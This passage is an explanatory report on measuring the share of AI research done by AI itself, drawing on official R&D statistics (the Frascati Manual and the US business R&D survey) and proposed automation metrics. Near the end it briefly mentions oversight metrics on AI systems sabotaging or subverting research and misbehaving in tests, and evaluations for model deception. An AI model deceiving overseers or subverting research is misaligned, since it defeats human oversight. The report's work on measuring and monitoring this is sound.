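# Measuring how much AI research is done by AI with the methods of research and development statistics

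## How official statistics count research and development

Research and development (R&D) statistics are official figures on how much money and labour go into producing new knowledge and new products. The United States has collected them from businesses since 1953, and most other countries now do something similar. The figures cover how much businesses spend on R&D and how many people they employ to do it. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also use their own AI systems for part of the work of building the next ones, but no official figure shows how large that part is.

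AI R&D is the work of developing and improving AI systems, including research on their safety and security. The most relevant companies here are the developers, which train the most capable AI models. When AI does research for them, it usually works as an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor. This work takes compute, or computing power, which people measure in operations, chip-hours or money. Inference means running a trained model. An agent repairing a faulty training script uses compute for inference, while the training run that follows uses it for training.

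### The Frascati Manual

In June 1963 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, met national experts on R&D statistics in Frascati, Italy. They produced a "Proposed Standard Practice" for R&D surveys, which soon became known as the Frascati Manual. The current edition, the seventh, is the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), and statisticians well beyond the OECD's member countries follow it. Since 2008 the international rules for national accounts have treated R&D spending as investment, and they take their definition of R&D from the Manual. A change in what counts as R&D would therefore affect gross domestic product figures.

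The OECD defines R&D as "creative and systematic work" that aims to add to existing knowledge and find new applications for it. Because this definition is broad, an activity must also meet five criteria to count as R&D.

To count as R&D, work must be novel. A business must aim for findings that are new to the company and not already in use in its industry, so copying or reverse engineering a rival's product does not count. The work must also be creative, meaning that it pursues original ideas that improve on existing knowledge. Processing data is not R&D, but developing a new method of processing data can be. Finally, the work must be uncertain, meaning that nobody can say precisely at the outset what the result will be, how much it will cost or how long it will take. A prototype that tests a risky technical concept meets this criterion, but a pre-production unit that a company builds to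 obtain a certificate does not.

The work must also be systematic, meaning that somebody plans it, budgets for it and keeps records. The results must be transferable or reproducible. Results of failed experiments count, and so do findings that a company keeps secret, as long as it records them so that its other researchers can use them.

These criteria depend heavily on the purpose of the work. A routine blood test is medical care, but the same test counts as R&D when it is part of a special programme for patients on a new drug. Many cases in AI development are similarly hard to classify, because much of it is software work that may or may not aim at anything new.

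The OECD then divides R&D into three types:

- basic research, which seeks new knowledge of underlying phenomena with no particular application in view;
- applied research, which seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim;
- experimental development, which draws on existing knowledge, and adds to it, in order to make new products or processes or improve old ones.

China's National Bureau of Statistics (国家统计局) defines R&D in nearly the same words as the standard and divides it into the same types in its annual bulletin on science spending, *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报* (2026). Chinese organisations spent about 3.93 trillion yuan on R&D in 2025, or 2.80% of gross domestic product. Experimental development took 81.5% of the money and basic research 7.2%. Businesses accounted for 77.4% of the total, so information about Chinese R&D has to come mainly from companies. In the United States, the Federal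 Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) puts the combined share of businesses and nonprofit organisations at nearly 75%.

### Counting money and people

The organisation that performs the research reports the spending on it. Suppose a carmaker pays a university laboratory to study batteries. The laboratory reports the spending as R&D it performed and names the carmaker as the source of the funds. If statisticians added the carmaker's payment to the laboratory's spending, they would count the same money twice.

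Under the Frascati rules, an organisation that performs R&D divides its R&D spending into current costs and capital purchases. Current costs are labour costs for its own R&D staff and other current costs, such as materials, rent and outside services. Capital purchases cover land and buildings, machinery and equipment, and software or other intellectual property that the organisation will use for more than a year.

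Company accounts treat equipment purchases differently from the Frascati rules, which matters for businesses that buy many chips. If a cluster of chips costs $10 million and lasts five years, the company reports $10 million in the year of purchase under the Frascati rules and nothing afterwards. In its ordinary accounts, it might record $2 million of depreciation in each of the five years. American businesses include depreciation, rather than capital purchases, in the R&D expense they report. To make the totals comparable with other countries', the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US agency responsible for R&D figures, subtracts the depreciation and adds the capital purchases.

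Official statistics count R&D staff in two ways. The head count is the number of people who do any R&D. A full-time equivalent is one person working full time on R&D for a year, or several part-timers whose work adds up to that. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey* (2024), a questionnaire for companies, gives three examples. Fifty employees who do nothing but R&D make 50 full-time equivalents. Sixty full-time employees who spend a quarter of their time on it make 15. Twenty part-timers who average 20 hours of a 40-hour week make 10. A company with all of these people would have a head count of 130 but only 75 full-time equivalents, so saying that a laboratory "has 130 researchers" can mislead if the unit isn't given.

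Companies must also break down the head count by occupation into researchers (scientists, engineers and their managers), technicians and equivalent staff, and support staff such as clerks. They exclude security guards and cafeteria workers because these workers support research only indirectly. A separate question covers leased and temporary workers.

### One survey, from sample to publication

That questionnaire is part of the Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (BERD), which the Census Bureau ran jointly with NCSES. The 2023 survey is a good example because NCSES documents it in detail.

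The Census Bureau started from its Business Register, a database of more than 8.7 million business establishments that draws largely on tax returns. It kept for-profit companies with at least ten employees in the United States and left out a few industries, such as farming and education. That gave 1,157,000 companies. Only about 32,000 of them had reported any R&D in the past, and for most of the others, the bureau didn't know whether they did any.

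The Bureau selected 46,000 companies from this list. It always included the companies with the largest known R&D or the largest payrolls, and for most of the others, the chance of selection rose with size. A simple random draw would have yielded thousands of companies with no research to report and would probably have missed some of the largest companies. About 21,000 of the selected companies had a record of R&D, and 25,000 had none that the Bureau knew of. A large AI developer would appear in such a sample every year, provided that the Bureau had its size right.

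Each company then received a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. A company certain to be selected had a weight of 1 and represented only itself. A company with a chance of 0.004 had a weight of 250, and its answers represented 250 companies like it.

The survey goes to one coordinator in each company, who collects answers from the accountants, the personnel department and the research managers. The first substantial question is about worldwide R&D expense. Publicly traded companies use the figure they already give investors in their annual reports. The coordinator then removes items such as research that customers paid for, which goes in a separate section, and technical services that are not part of an R&D project. The coordinator divides the rest among twelve lines, including salaries, leased equipment, depreciation and purchased services. Further questions cover location,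 capital purchases, staff and type of research. The U.S. Census Bureau says that estimates are acceptable, and companies with less than $1 million of R&D fill in a shorter worksheet.

The Bureau runs several hundred automated checks to catch mistakes in companies' answers. About two thirds look for arithmetic errors and contradictions, and the rest flag unusual values for an analyst to review. If a company leaves a question blank and does not respond to follow-up, analysts or programs fill in a value based on its earlier answers, its published accounts or the answers of similar companies.

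Some companies do not answer at all, although the law requires it. In 2023 the response rate was 71%. This is less bad than it looks: among companies with known R&D, those that responded accounted for 94% of the group's weighted size. To compensate for the missing ones, the statisticians scale up the respondents. If the respondents in a group of similar companies account for 80% of its weighted size, each gets an adjustment factor of 100/80, or 1.25. The national estimate is then a sum over companies:

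estimate = sum of (sampling weight × adjustment factor × reported or filled-in amount)

For total R&D that companies performed in the United States, NCSES gives a relative standard error of 0.27%. This covers only the error that comes from surveying a sample. NCSES has no measure of the error that arises when companies understand "R&D" differently from the statisticians. The 2023 survey itself shows that this error can be large. Some respondents reviewed their reporting practices and dropped spending that did not meet the definition. This made the national total meaningfully lower than it would have been under the old practices, even though the underlying research may not have changed. NCSES did not revise the earlier years. A survey of AI research could have the same problem, because it would depend on a few companies, and a change in how one of them reports could look like a trend in the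 research.

Before publication, the Census Bureau replaces any number that would let a reader work out a single company's answer with a "D". It often must remove a second number too, because a reader could otherwise recover the first by subtraction. The tables for 2023 appeared in September 2025. NCSES combines the business figures with those for government, universities and nonprofit organisations to produce the national totals.

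BERD ended as a separate survey after the 2024 round, and its content moved into the Annual Business Survey, a broader questionnaire that also covers innovation and the characteristics of business owners. The U.S. Census Bureau and NCSES's *Survey Operations Plan for the Annual Business Survey (ABS) Reference Year 2025* (2026) sets the sample at 222,000 businesses and 8,000 nonprofit organisations. In this first year, the survey keeps the old sampling procedures and the account managers, Census staff who deal personally with the companies that do the most R&D. Collection began in May 2026 and runs to the end of the year. Some questions have changed, but the basic method is the one described above.

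### What the survey means by artificial intelligence

Companies have answered questions about AI in this survey since the 2018 round. On the 2024 form, the U.S. Census Bureau asks what percentage of a company's domestic R&D "was for artificial intelligence", which it defines as "a branch of computer science and engineering devoted to making machines intelligent". NCSES's longer definition includes speech recognition, machine vision, recommender systems and text generation.

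The question about AI is most naturally read as asking about research on AI, rather than research that uses AI. It appears under the heading "technology focus", next to parallel questions about software, biotechnology and nanotechnology, and a company may count the same project under more than one of them. The wording leaves some room for interpretation, so a drug company that trains a model to screen molecules might reasonably classify that work as AI, biotechnology or both. Even then, the company would be classifying the project by its technology, not estimating how much of it a machine carried out.

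A developer might spend its entire research budget on AI, with people doing all the work in the first year and agents doing half of it in the second. The correct answer to the Census Bureau's question would be 100% in both years. Answers to the one official question about AI in R&D therefore cannot show the increase in automation at the companies where automation of AI research matters most.

R&D spending figures usefully measure how much money goes into the field. The St. Louis Fed's *The Changing Face of U.S. Corporate R&D Investment* (2026) describes AI-related R&D spending as surging. But such a surge could reflect more researchers, better-paid researchers, more chips or more work by AI agents.

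Other official surveys cover the use of AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses were using AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. The Bureau repeats this survey every two weeks, so its figures are far more current than anything in BERD. However, they count businesses, so a restaurant that writes its menus with a chatbot counts the same as a developer whose agents run experiments all night. NCSES's *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Impact on Employees*, with data for 2021, measures the use of AI separately from R&D on AI. Calculating the share of AI R&D that AI performs would require data on how much AI is used within R&D on AI.

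### People do research, machines are purchases

Adding one more question to the form would not be enough, because the whole system is built on the assumption that people do the research. Under the creativity criterion, the OECD excludes routine changes to products from R&D and concludes that "a human input is inherent to creativity in R&D". An R&D project therefore requires the contribution of a researcher. The guidance on recognising a project adds that the researcher must be working in that role, while technicians and support staff are optional.

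The exclusion of routine work from R&D implies a need for people only if people alone can do non-routine work. That assumption was safe to leave unstated in 1963, and even in 2015, because researchers chose what to look at through a microscope and set up the calculations that a computer ran. It is much less safe with agents that can design an experiment, run it and write up the result. Taken literally, the requirement for people would exclude a project without any human researcher from R&D, however novel and uncertain it was. Automation could then reduce measured research while new knowledge increased.

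Partial automation is a more immediate problem than the extreme case of complete automation, because it leaves no clear trace in the statistics. R&D statistics record people by occupation and by the share of their working time spent on R&D. They record machines as costs, under equipment, software, depreciation and purchased services. They have no category for work done by a machine and no full-time equivalent for an AI agent.

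The effect is easiest to see in R&D spending per full-time equivalent, a ratio that statistical offices already publish. China's National Bureau of Statistics (国家统计局) put the country's 2025 figure at 487,000 yuan. If an AI laboratory spends $40 million a year and employs 100 full-time equivalents, its ratio is $400,000. If it then replaces half its staff with agents that cost as much as the departing staff did, the ratio doubles to $800,000. A second laboratory with the same initial budget and staff might also let half its staff go, but use no agents and spend the savings on renting chips for larger training runs. It would report the same total spending, staff and ratio as the first. If the first laboratory rents its agents from a cloud provider, the money may well appear on the same line of the form too.

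## Which activities count as AI research and development

The share of AI research done by AI is the research that AI does divided by all the work that counts as AI research. That total is hard to determine for software companies because many of them do not separate research from other engineering. Amazon told the US securities regulator in 2016 that it researches, develops and maintains new and existing products at the same time, and that any dividing line would be "imprecise". It still publishes only a broader figure for technology spending. To include Amazon in its June 2026 release of company data, the OECD had to estimate the company's R&D from its tax credits (*The case for timely business R&D data*, 2026).

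### A test for software

Under the Frascati Manual, a software project counts as R&D if its completion depends on a scientific or technological advance and it aims to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty systematically. This rule has proved hard to apply, and software is now one of the main subjects on which the OECD receives requests for clarification. The rule also matters because nearly 43% of American business R&D in 2021 went into software. Both facts come from the February 2025 consultation draft of the OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement*. The OECD has since published the final version as complementary guidance to the Manual.

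In the draft, the OECD separates two situations. In one, a company writes or buys software for use inside a research project. The company then asks three questions:

- Does the project as a whole meet the five Frascati criteria (novel, creative, uncertain, systematic and transferable or reproducible)?
- Is the software necessary, so that the project would not be viable without it?
- Is the software only for this project? If it has other uses, the company counts only part of the cost.

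A program that records the results of a life-science experiment can pass all three tests, even if any competent programmer could have written it. Only the project as a whole has to be novel, not every task within it. This matters a great deal for AI research because much of the work is ordinary programming.

In the other situation, the software is itself the goal, and the software project must meet the five criteria in its own right. The Frascati criterion of uncertainty requires scientific or technical doubt, so doubt about whether customers will buy the product does not count. Originality in the copyright sense is also not enough to meet the creativity criterion. The OECD also summarises advice from the UK tax authority on telling research from routine development. Under this advice, combining standard technologies is routine if a competent professional in the field could readily deduce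 how to make them work together, and can be R&D otherwise.

The draft also goes through a machine learning project stage by stage. Planning counts to the extent that it deals with technical questions, such as whether machine learning can solve the problem. Preparing data counts if it is an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project. Building the model is usually experimental development at best, even when the engineers call it research, because most engineers start from a library of existing models. Monitoring and maintenance almost never count. The OECD takes these stages from an industrial standard for machine learning applications, and they fit a bank training a fraud detector better than an AI developer. The general criteria are a better guide for AI developers because they often have no existing model to start from.

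### Seven borderline cases

**A small experiment**, such as training a small model to test whether a new way of ordering the training data helps, counts as R&D. Nobody knows the answer beforehand, the team keeps records, and even a negative result adds knowledge. The OECD describes a similar case from Australian tax guidance, in which a fictional company trains a model to predict soil moisture from satellite images and weather data. Experts could not say in advance which variables would work, so the repeated training runs qualify as R&D. Rerunning a rival's published experiment only to learn the technique would not qualify.

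**The final large training run**, which produces the model that a company will release, is the hardest case to classify. The developer cannot know exactly how capable the model will be, and the run may fail. But the developer may also be applying a method it has already tested at smaller scale to make a product it will sell. The Frascati Manual covers a similar case, the first of a new line of icebreakers or nuclear power stations. The builder may rely almost entirely on existing technology and use the result immediately, so the OECD counts only the extra cost that comes from the project's experimental nature as R&D.

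By that rule, a run at a new scale or with a new method is partly R&D, while retraining a model by a known recipe is production. But nobody can say what a training run would have cost without its experimental part. A developer could report the final run on a separate line so that readers can include or exclude it.

**Buying or labelling data** counts as R&D when the company does it solely or mainly for a research project. Even repetitive work such as labelling photographs can count, because the three questions above apply to the whole project, and a project to train a new kind of image model may be impossible without labels. A contractor that does the labelling has usually performed no R&D of its own. The developer records the bill as a purchased service or, if it will use the dataset for research for years, as a capital purchase. If the data are also used in the ordinary business, the developer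 needs to split the cost between research and other uses.

**A safety evaluation before release** may or may not count as R&D. The OECD excludes routine compliance with regulations and routine tests, even when research staff carry them out, but includes work on new testing methods. The UK tax authority asks whether the results feed back into development or only confirm that a finished product works. An evaluation that looks for unknown forms of deception, and could send the model back for more training, is therefore R&D, while running last year's question set to complete a release form is not. The convention for clinical trials supports this distinction. The three phases before a drug's approval count as R&D, but later trials count only if they bring a further scientific or technological advance.

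**Keeping a computing cluster running** counts as R&D only to the extent that the cluster serves research. The OECD illustrates this rule with libraries, counting one that exists mainly for a laboratory's researchers but not a documentation centre open to all of a company's staff. Most developers use their chips both to train new models and to serve customers. If 70% of a cluster's chip-hours go to research, it is reasonable to count 70% of the upkeep.

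**Building a product on a finished model** normally does not count as R&D. Connecting a model to a calendar or giving it a new interface uses known methods, and the OECD states that a new application of software is not by itself an advance. Work on a problem that known methods cannot solve does count. For example, if a product team finds that the model loses track of long conversations and researchers have to develop a new training method to fix this, the researchers' work is R&D even though the problem arose in product development.

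A customer's use of the model does not become research when the developer later trains on the conversation. Similarly, the Manual excludes unemployment surveys from R&D even if economists use the data for research. The classification depends on why the data was originally collected, and the customer only wanted help with, for example, a letter. Selecting and cleaning the conversations for a training project does count as R&D. Paying for the right to use them would also count, because the OECD makes an exception for data that researchers have to buy. The compute used to answer the customer does not count, since otherwise a developer could report most of its commercial traffic as research.

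### Can an agent's work meet the criteria?

Suppose a researcher gives an agent a training script to run overnight. The agent tries 500 combinations of settings, such as how strongly the model adjusts after each error, and reports the best one. This seems not to count as R&D under the Frascati Manual, since the OECD says that finding the best settings for a welding machine is not R&D. But the Australian company also tried one combination after another, and its work did count.

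The difference lies in the project. The welders have a finished product and want to make it faster, while the irrigation company does not yet know whether its idea works. On its own, the agent's search is not creative, because a simple loop could run through the same list, and it involves little uncertainty. Nobody knows which setting will perform best, but one of them will, and the researcher can work out the cost of 500 runs beforehand. But the search counts as R&D when it is a necessary part of a project with an open question, just as a technician's measurements do.

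Now suppose the agent itself finds that a model fails on long documents, hypothesizes that the training data contained too few of them, and designs an experiment to test this. The outcome is uncertain because the hypothesis may be wrong. If the idea is original and not obvious, the work is also creative by any standard based on the idea rather than its author.

The remaining obstacle is the Manual's requirement for a human researcher. The OECD's 2025 draft describes this person as responsible for the "formulation, planning, and/or oversight" of R&D, and says that the company must have at least one. Because of the "and/or", someone who only oversees the agents would seem to qualify. Nearly every developer could meet that condition today, even one whose agents produced most of the ideas. A project that ran without any human oversight would still not count as R&D, so a measure of automation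 should drop the requirement.

The OECD warns that automating machine learning may turn its stages into routine work, which would call into question whether whole projects are R&D. Whether an outcome is uncertain also depends on who is predicting it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. As such predictions improve, a well-equipped professional will be able to foresee the outcomes of more experiments.

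Excluding work from R&D once it becomes routine could lower the measured share of research done by AI even when agents do the same work as before. Suppose agents do 500 of a company's 1,000 hours of research work. If the company reclassifies 400 of the agents' hours as routine and removes them, the agents' share drops from 50% to 17%, or 100 hours out of 600. Classifying projects rather than tasks prevents most of this, since routine work inside an R&D project still counts. Where whole projects become routine, a statistical office could publish the share under both the old and the new classification for a few years.

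### The four stages of AI research

AI researchers who study automation mostly start from a description of their own work. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Their tasks fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. His diagram of the research process shows only the first four, and Chan and colleagues build their definition on the same four stages:

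- **Ideas:** thinking of research questions and deciding which to pursue first.
- **Experiment design:** planning the test, writing and debugging the code, and collecting or generating datasets.
- **Running experiments:** spreading the work across many machines and watching large training runs for signs of failure.
- **Analysis:** working out what the results mean and what to try next.

This definition is narrower than the Frascati one in some places. Writing up findings and maintaining a research cluster are both R&D under the Manual, but neither clearly fits into the four stages. Owen also excludes chip design because it is not part of an AI researcher's job, even though better chips speed up AI research. If AI began to design much better chips, a share based on the four stages would not change.

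The four stages are too loose in another respect, because they describe what people do but not why they do it. An engineer who debugs a training script and one who debugs a shopping assistant do much the same task, and a company could plausibly file both under experiment design. It therefore works best to use the Frascati criteria to select the projects and the four stages to divide up the work inside them.

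The stages also take very different amounts of time. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), a shorter account of the same interviews, Owen reports that forming hypotheses and planning seem to take relatively little of a project's time, whereas all eight participants described coding and debugging as time-consuming. Measured in hours, the four stages are therefore mostly engineering, and an agent that wrote all the code but contributed no ideas would score very highly. Eight interviews from 2024 are weak evidence for exact proportions, which have probably shifted since. Chan and colleagues expect automation to move people towards checking that experiments were designed and run correctly, so survey designers would have to specify which stage checking belongs to.

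### One company, three shares

The choice of denominator can change the measured share of research done by AI more than a year of automation does. The hypothetical developer below has 3,000 hours of technical work in a week, measured by the time people would need to do it.

| Activity | All work (hours) | Done by agents (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 100 | 10 |
| Experiment design, including code and data | 600 | 400 |
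| Running experiments | 200 | 80 |
| Analysis | 100 | 10 |
| **Four stages** | **1,000** | **500 (50%)** |
| Reading other work and writing up results | 300 | 60 |
| Upkeep of the research cluster | 200 | 40 |
| **Four stages and research support** | **1,500** | **600 (40%)** |
| Building products on finished models | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| **All technical work** | **3,000** | **1,800 (60%)** |

All three percentages are correct. The middle scope is closest to the Frascati definition and gives the lowest percentage, because agents do little of the reading, writing and upkeep it includes. The broadest scope gives the highest, because product work suits agents well in this example. Widening the denominator can raise or lower the share, so a reader who sees only "60%" cannot adjust for which activities were counted.

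The same confusion can affect comparisons over time. If agents took over the remaining 300 hours of product work, the automated share of all technical work would rise from 60% to 70%, but research would be no more automated than before. Including the final training run would barely change any of these figures, because it takes few working hours. But it uses a lot of compute, so including it could greatly change a share based on spending.

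## What the share of research done by AI can mean

Two people can agree exactly on which work counts as AI R&D and still disagree about how much of it AI does, because one is thinking of money and the other of code. Talk of AI's share of research often mixes up five quantities:

- **The share of cost** is the part of the spending that pays for AI. The simplest version is the agent spending share, which is spending on agents that do research work, divided by that spending plus research staff costs.
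- **The share of tasks**, or task share, is the percentage of research tasks that AI performs at or above a stated level. The tasks need weights, such as the hours a person would need for each, because otherwise renaming a file counts as much as designing an experiment.
- **The share of output** is the part of some countable product, usually code, that AI made.
- **The saving in working time** is the number of hours that people no longer spend on the same work. Expressed as a ratio, it becomes uplift, or how many times more work people get done with AI than without it.
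- **The gain in pace** is how much faster research moves forward and, in the end, how much faster AI systems improve.

Uplift and pace are not shares at all, but people often treat them as if they were.

The published figures also measure different things. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI R&D its own AI performs, which is a task share. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covers the pace of AI R&D at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) includes the number of lines of code changed and spending on agents relative to staff costs.

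### One project, five answers

Suppose a research team wants to test a new training method. Without AI, the project takes 100 hours of staff time and another 100 hours of waiting for experiments to run, so it takes 200 hours from start to finish. At $250 an hour, the staff cost $25,000.

The team then gives an agent the tasks that used to take 60 of the staff hours, and the agent costs $500. People still do the other 40 hours and spend 10 hours reviewing the agent's work, so the staff cost falls to $12,500. The experiments take as long as before. The agent writes 90% of the code, and its running time is short enough to ignore.

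| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent spending share | $500 ÷ ($500 + $12,500) | about 4% |
| Task share, weighted by the hours people would need | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Share of code | agent's lines ÷ all lines | 90% |
| Output per staff hour (uplift) | 100 ÷ 50 | 2 times |
| Pace of the project | 200 ÷ 150 | 1.33 times |

The agent's share of spending is so low because the agent is cheap. People would have charged $15,000 for the same work, 30 times as much. If the agent's price rose tenfold, its share of spending would rise from 4% to 29% for the same work. Falling prices could also keep the share from rising when automation really had increased.

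The code share is higher than the task share because the agent took over most of the programming, while people kept much of the work that produces no code, such as choosing the question and interpreting the results.

A task share of 60% only doubles output per staff hour because people spend time on review. Without review, they would spend 40 hours on the project and the uplift would be 2.5. If review took 60 hours, the team would save no time, but the task share would still be 60%. Counting the original 10 hours of review as a research task would lower the task share to 60 hours out of 110, or 55%.

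The pace rises least because AI doesn't shorten the wait for experiments. Even if an agent did all the staff work instantly, the experiments would still take 100 hours, so this project could go at most twice as fast. The company as a whole might gain more, because its researchers could start another project while they wait. They could finish up to twice as many projects in a year if the company had enough compute for twice as many experiments.

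Estimates for a real company vary in a similar way. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this means for research. If researchers spent half their time on code before AI, Kwa's simplest model gives an uplift of about 2.8, but the overall pace is only about 1.8 times as fast after allowing for research's dependence on compute. Kwa's central estimate of uplift is around 2.5. OpenAI, in the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), also expects overall progress to rise less than its figures for agent use and code, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

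How much people use AI is a separate measure. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they used Claude, the company's AI model, in 59% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to it. Treating the 59% as a task share would therefore greatly overstate how much Claude did by itself.

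### Work that exists only because AI is cheap

The calculations for the invented project assume that the team does the same work with AI as without it. In practice, people also use AI for work they would never have done by hand. Suppose the agent builds an interactive dashboard of the results for an extra $100, with no extra staff time. A person would have needed 40 hours to build it, so without AI nobody would have done so.

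Automation means that AI carries out work that people did or would otherwise have to do. The dashboard doesn't qualify, because people hadn't done that work and wouldn't have had to, so it saved no human hours. Counting it would raise the team's task share from 60% to 71% (100 hours out of 140) and its apparent uplift from 2 to 2.8.

In the same survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work "wouldn't have happened otherwise". The estimate is rough because the form, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offers only five bands, each 20 percentage points wide. Taken at face value, it means that about 16% of all their work was new. Claude then helped with about 51% of the work they would have done anyway, compared with 59% of all their work.

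METR (2026) found a higher proportion in a very small sample of its own staff's coding work. One staff member made eight code changes, 3.5 of which they would not have made without AI. Those 3.5 would have taken about 47% of the time needed to make all eight by hand.

In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) separates three kinds of uplift. The old tasks are those a person would do in a day without AI, and the new tasks are those the same person chooses when AI is available. METR's mathematical companion to the note gives formulas that amount to this:

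uplift on old tasks = hours the old tasks take without AI ÷ hours they take with AI

uplift on new tasks = hours the new tasks would take without AI ÷ hours they take with AI

Uplift in value is how many times more valuable the day's work becomes with AI. It normally lies between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks. Uplift on old tasks is too low because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. Uplift on new tasks is too high because it counts all the new work as if people would otherwise have done it without AI.

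METR illustrates this with a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take one hour each, and code changes, which take five. AI then cuts a code change to one hour, and the engineer still splits the day equally. The old day's work, four documents and 0.8 of a code change, now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 1.67. The new day's work, four documents and four code changes, would have taken 24 hours without AI, an uplift of 3. The uplift in value is 2.24 under METR's example formula, the square root of documents times code changes.

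For the invented project, the limits are 2 and 2.8. If the dashboard is worth as much to the team as 10 hours of the original work, the uplift in value is 2.2. The ordering depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task and choosing their work accordingly. METR warns that the ordering could reverse if people misjudge how much AI helps, or if they use AI partly to learn how it works.

Workers' reports fit the theory. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median gain was 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in value, depending on how the question was worded. METR thinks these self-reported gains may be too high.

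Statistical offices also face this problem when they measure inflation. When beef becomes expensive, people buy more chicken, so the measured rise in prices depends on whether the shopping basket dates from before or after the change. For AI research, an office could keep a fixed list of tasks from before AI and estimate each year how much of it AI can take over. The list would slowly go out of date, so the office would also need one based on current work. According to Cunningham (2025), researchers could use data on how people divided their time both before and after AI to estimate how readily people switch between tasks, and therefore how much they gain from AI.

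Work without AI is becoming harder to observe, however. When METR (2026) tried to compare software developers' work with and without AI, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed tasks on which AI probably helps most.

Leaving out all new work would also be a mistake. One Anthropic researcher described running many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to a problem. Perhaps nobody would have tried most of these approaches by hand, but one of them might solve the problem. It is better to report such work on a separate line than to leave it out or count it as hours saved.

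### Fourteen proposed metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, the broadest set so far, in four groups. Experimental metrics come from controlled tests of AI systems, survey metrics from staff responses, operational metrics from records of research as it happens, and organizational metrics from data on a company's people, spending and rules. The researchers rate each metric on how easily a company could collect it (feasibility) and how much it could reveal about the company or its employees (sensitivity).

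Ten of the metrics relate to the extent of automation. Chan and colleagues do not sort them by the five quantities, and some fit those quantities only loosely.

| Quantity | Metric and group | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Compute spending as a percentage of all AI R&D spending (organizational) | High | Moderate |
| Cost | Division of compute among activities, including internal agents (organizational) | Moderate to high | High |
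| Tasks | AI's scores on tests of AI R&D skills (experimental) | High | Low |
| Tasks | Comparison of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams (experimental) | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tasks | AI's part in high-stakes research decisions (survey) | Low to moderate | High |
| Tasks | Lists of what AI may do, and with how much human approval (organizational) | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
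| Output | None | – | – |
| Working time | Staff views on AI use and productivity (survey) | High | Low |
| Working time | How researchers divide their hours, from tracking software (operational) | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Working time | Number of researchers and spread of their performance (organizational) | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Pace | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given test score (experimental) | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |

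The other four metrics concern only oversight: whether a company's monitoring would catch an AI system told to sabotage research, how much AI systems tend to misbehave in tests, how often AI-generated work has defects, and how often AI systems try to subvert real research.

None of the ten directly gives the share of research done by AI. Test scores show what AI is able to do and permission lists show what it is allowed to do, but a company might use it for much less. The capital share, which is compute spending as a percentage of all AI R&D spending, includes the chips that run experiments as well as those that run agents. If the experiments in the invented project cost $20,000, its capital share is 44% before the team uses any AI and 62% afterwards. Most of that rise comes from lower spending on staff, and both figures are far above the 4% that went to the agent.

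Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to combine metrics. For example, data on how companies divide their compute could show whether a rising capital share comes from agents or from larger training runs. In their shorter summary of the work, they stress that no single metric tracks automation perfectly.

Statistical offices would already be familiar with some of the metrics. R&D surveys count researchers, by head and in full-time equivalents, and companies' personnel departments have the records. The capital share is also close to existing practice, because companies already separate labour from other R&D costs for their budgets and taxes. But official forms split compute across several lines, so a survey would need to combine it into one. Tracking researchers' hours would add detail that full-time equivalents lack, by showing whether people spend those hours writing code or checking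 an agent's code.

Other metrics have no real precedent in R&D statistics. The surveys go to companies rather than individual researchers, so they do not collect staff views on productivity. They record what equipment costs, but not which jobs it runs, how well it performs on tests or which decisions it influences. The fall in compute needed for a given score resembles a productivity statistic more than a measure of R&D.

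The metrics closest to existing statistics are fairly easy to collect but give only indirect evidence of what AI does. Asking how AI contributed to a decision to start a large training run would give much more direct evidence, but Chan and colleagues rate this metric the least feasible of the ten and among the most sensitive. They suggest that governments collect it confidentially, along with the capital share and the division of compute, and perhaps publish only industry totals. They do not say how high any figure would have to be to cause concern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds the same gap in the measurements that Anthropic and OpenAI have published since.

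## Spending on staff, computing and AI agents

Spending is an obvious first measure of automation because companies have to account for it. But company accounts sort costs by what the company bought, such as salaries, equipment or services, so a developer can look up what it paid its researchers last year but has to work out what its agents cost from the chips they ran on.

### Where the cost of an agent appears

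Suppose an agent spends a night repairing a training script. The cost can end up in different parts of the accounts, depending on who owns the model and the chips:

| How the company runs the agent | What it pays for | Frascati category |
|---|---|---|
| With another company's model | The agent's use of that model | Current cost |
| With its own model on rented chips | A large block of computing, of which the agent uses a little | Current cost |
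| With its own model on its own chips | The chips when it buys them, then electricity and upkeep | Capital purchase for the chips, current cost for the rest |

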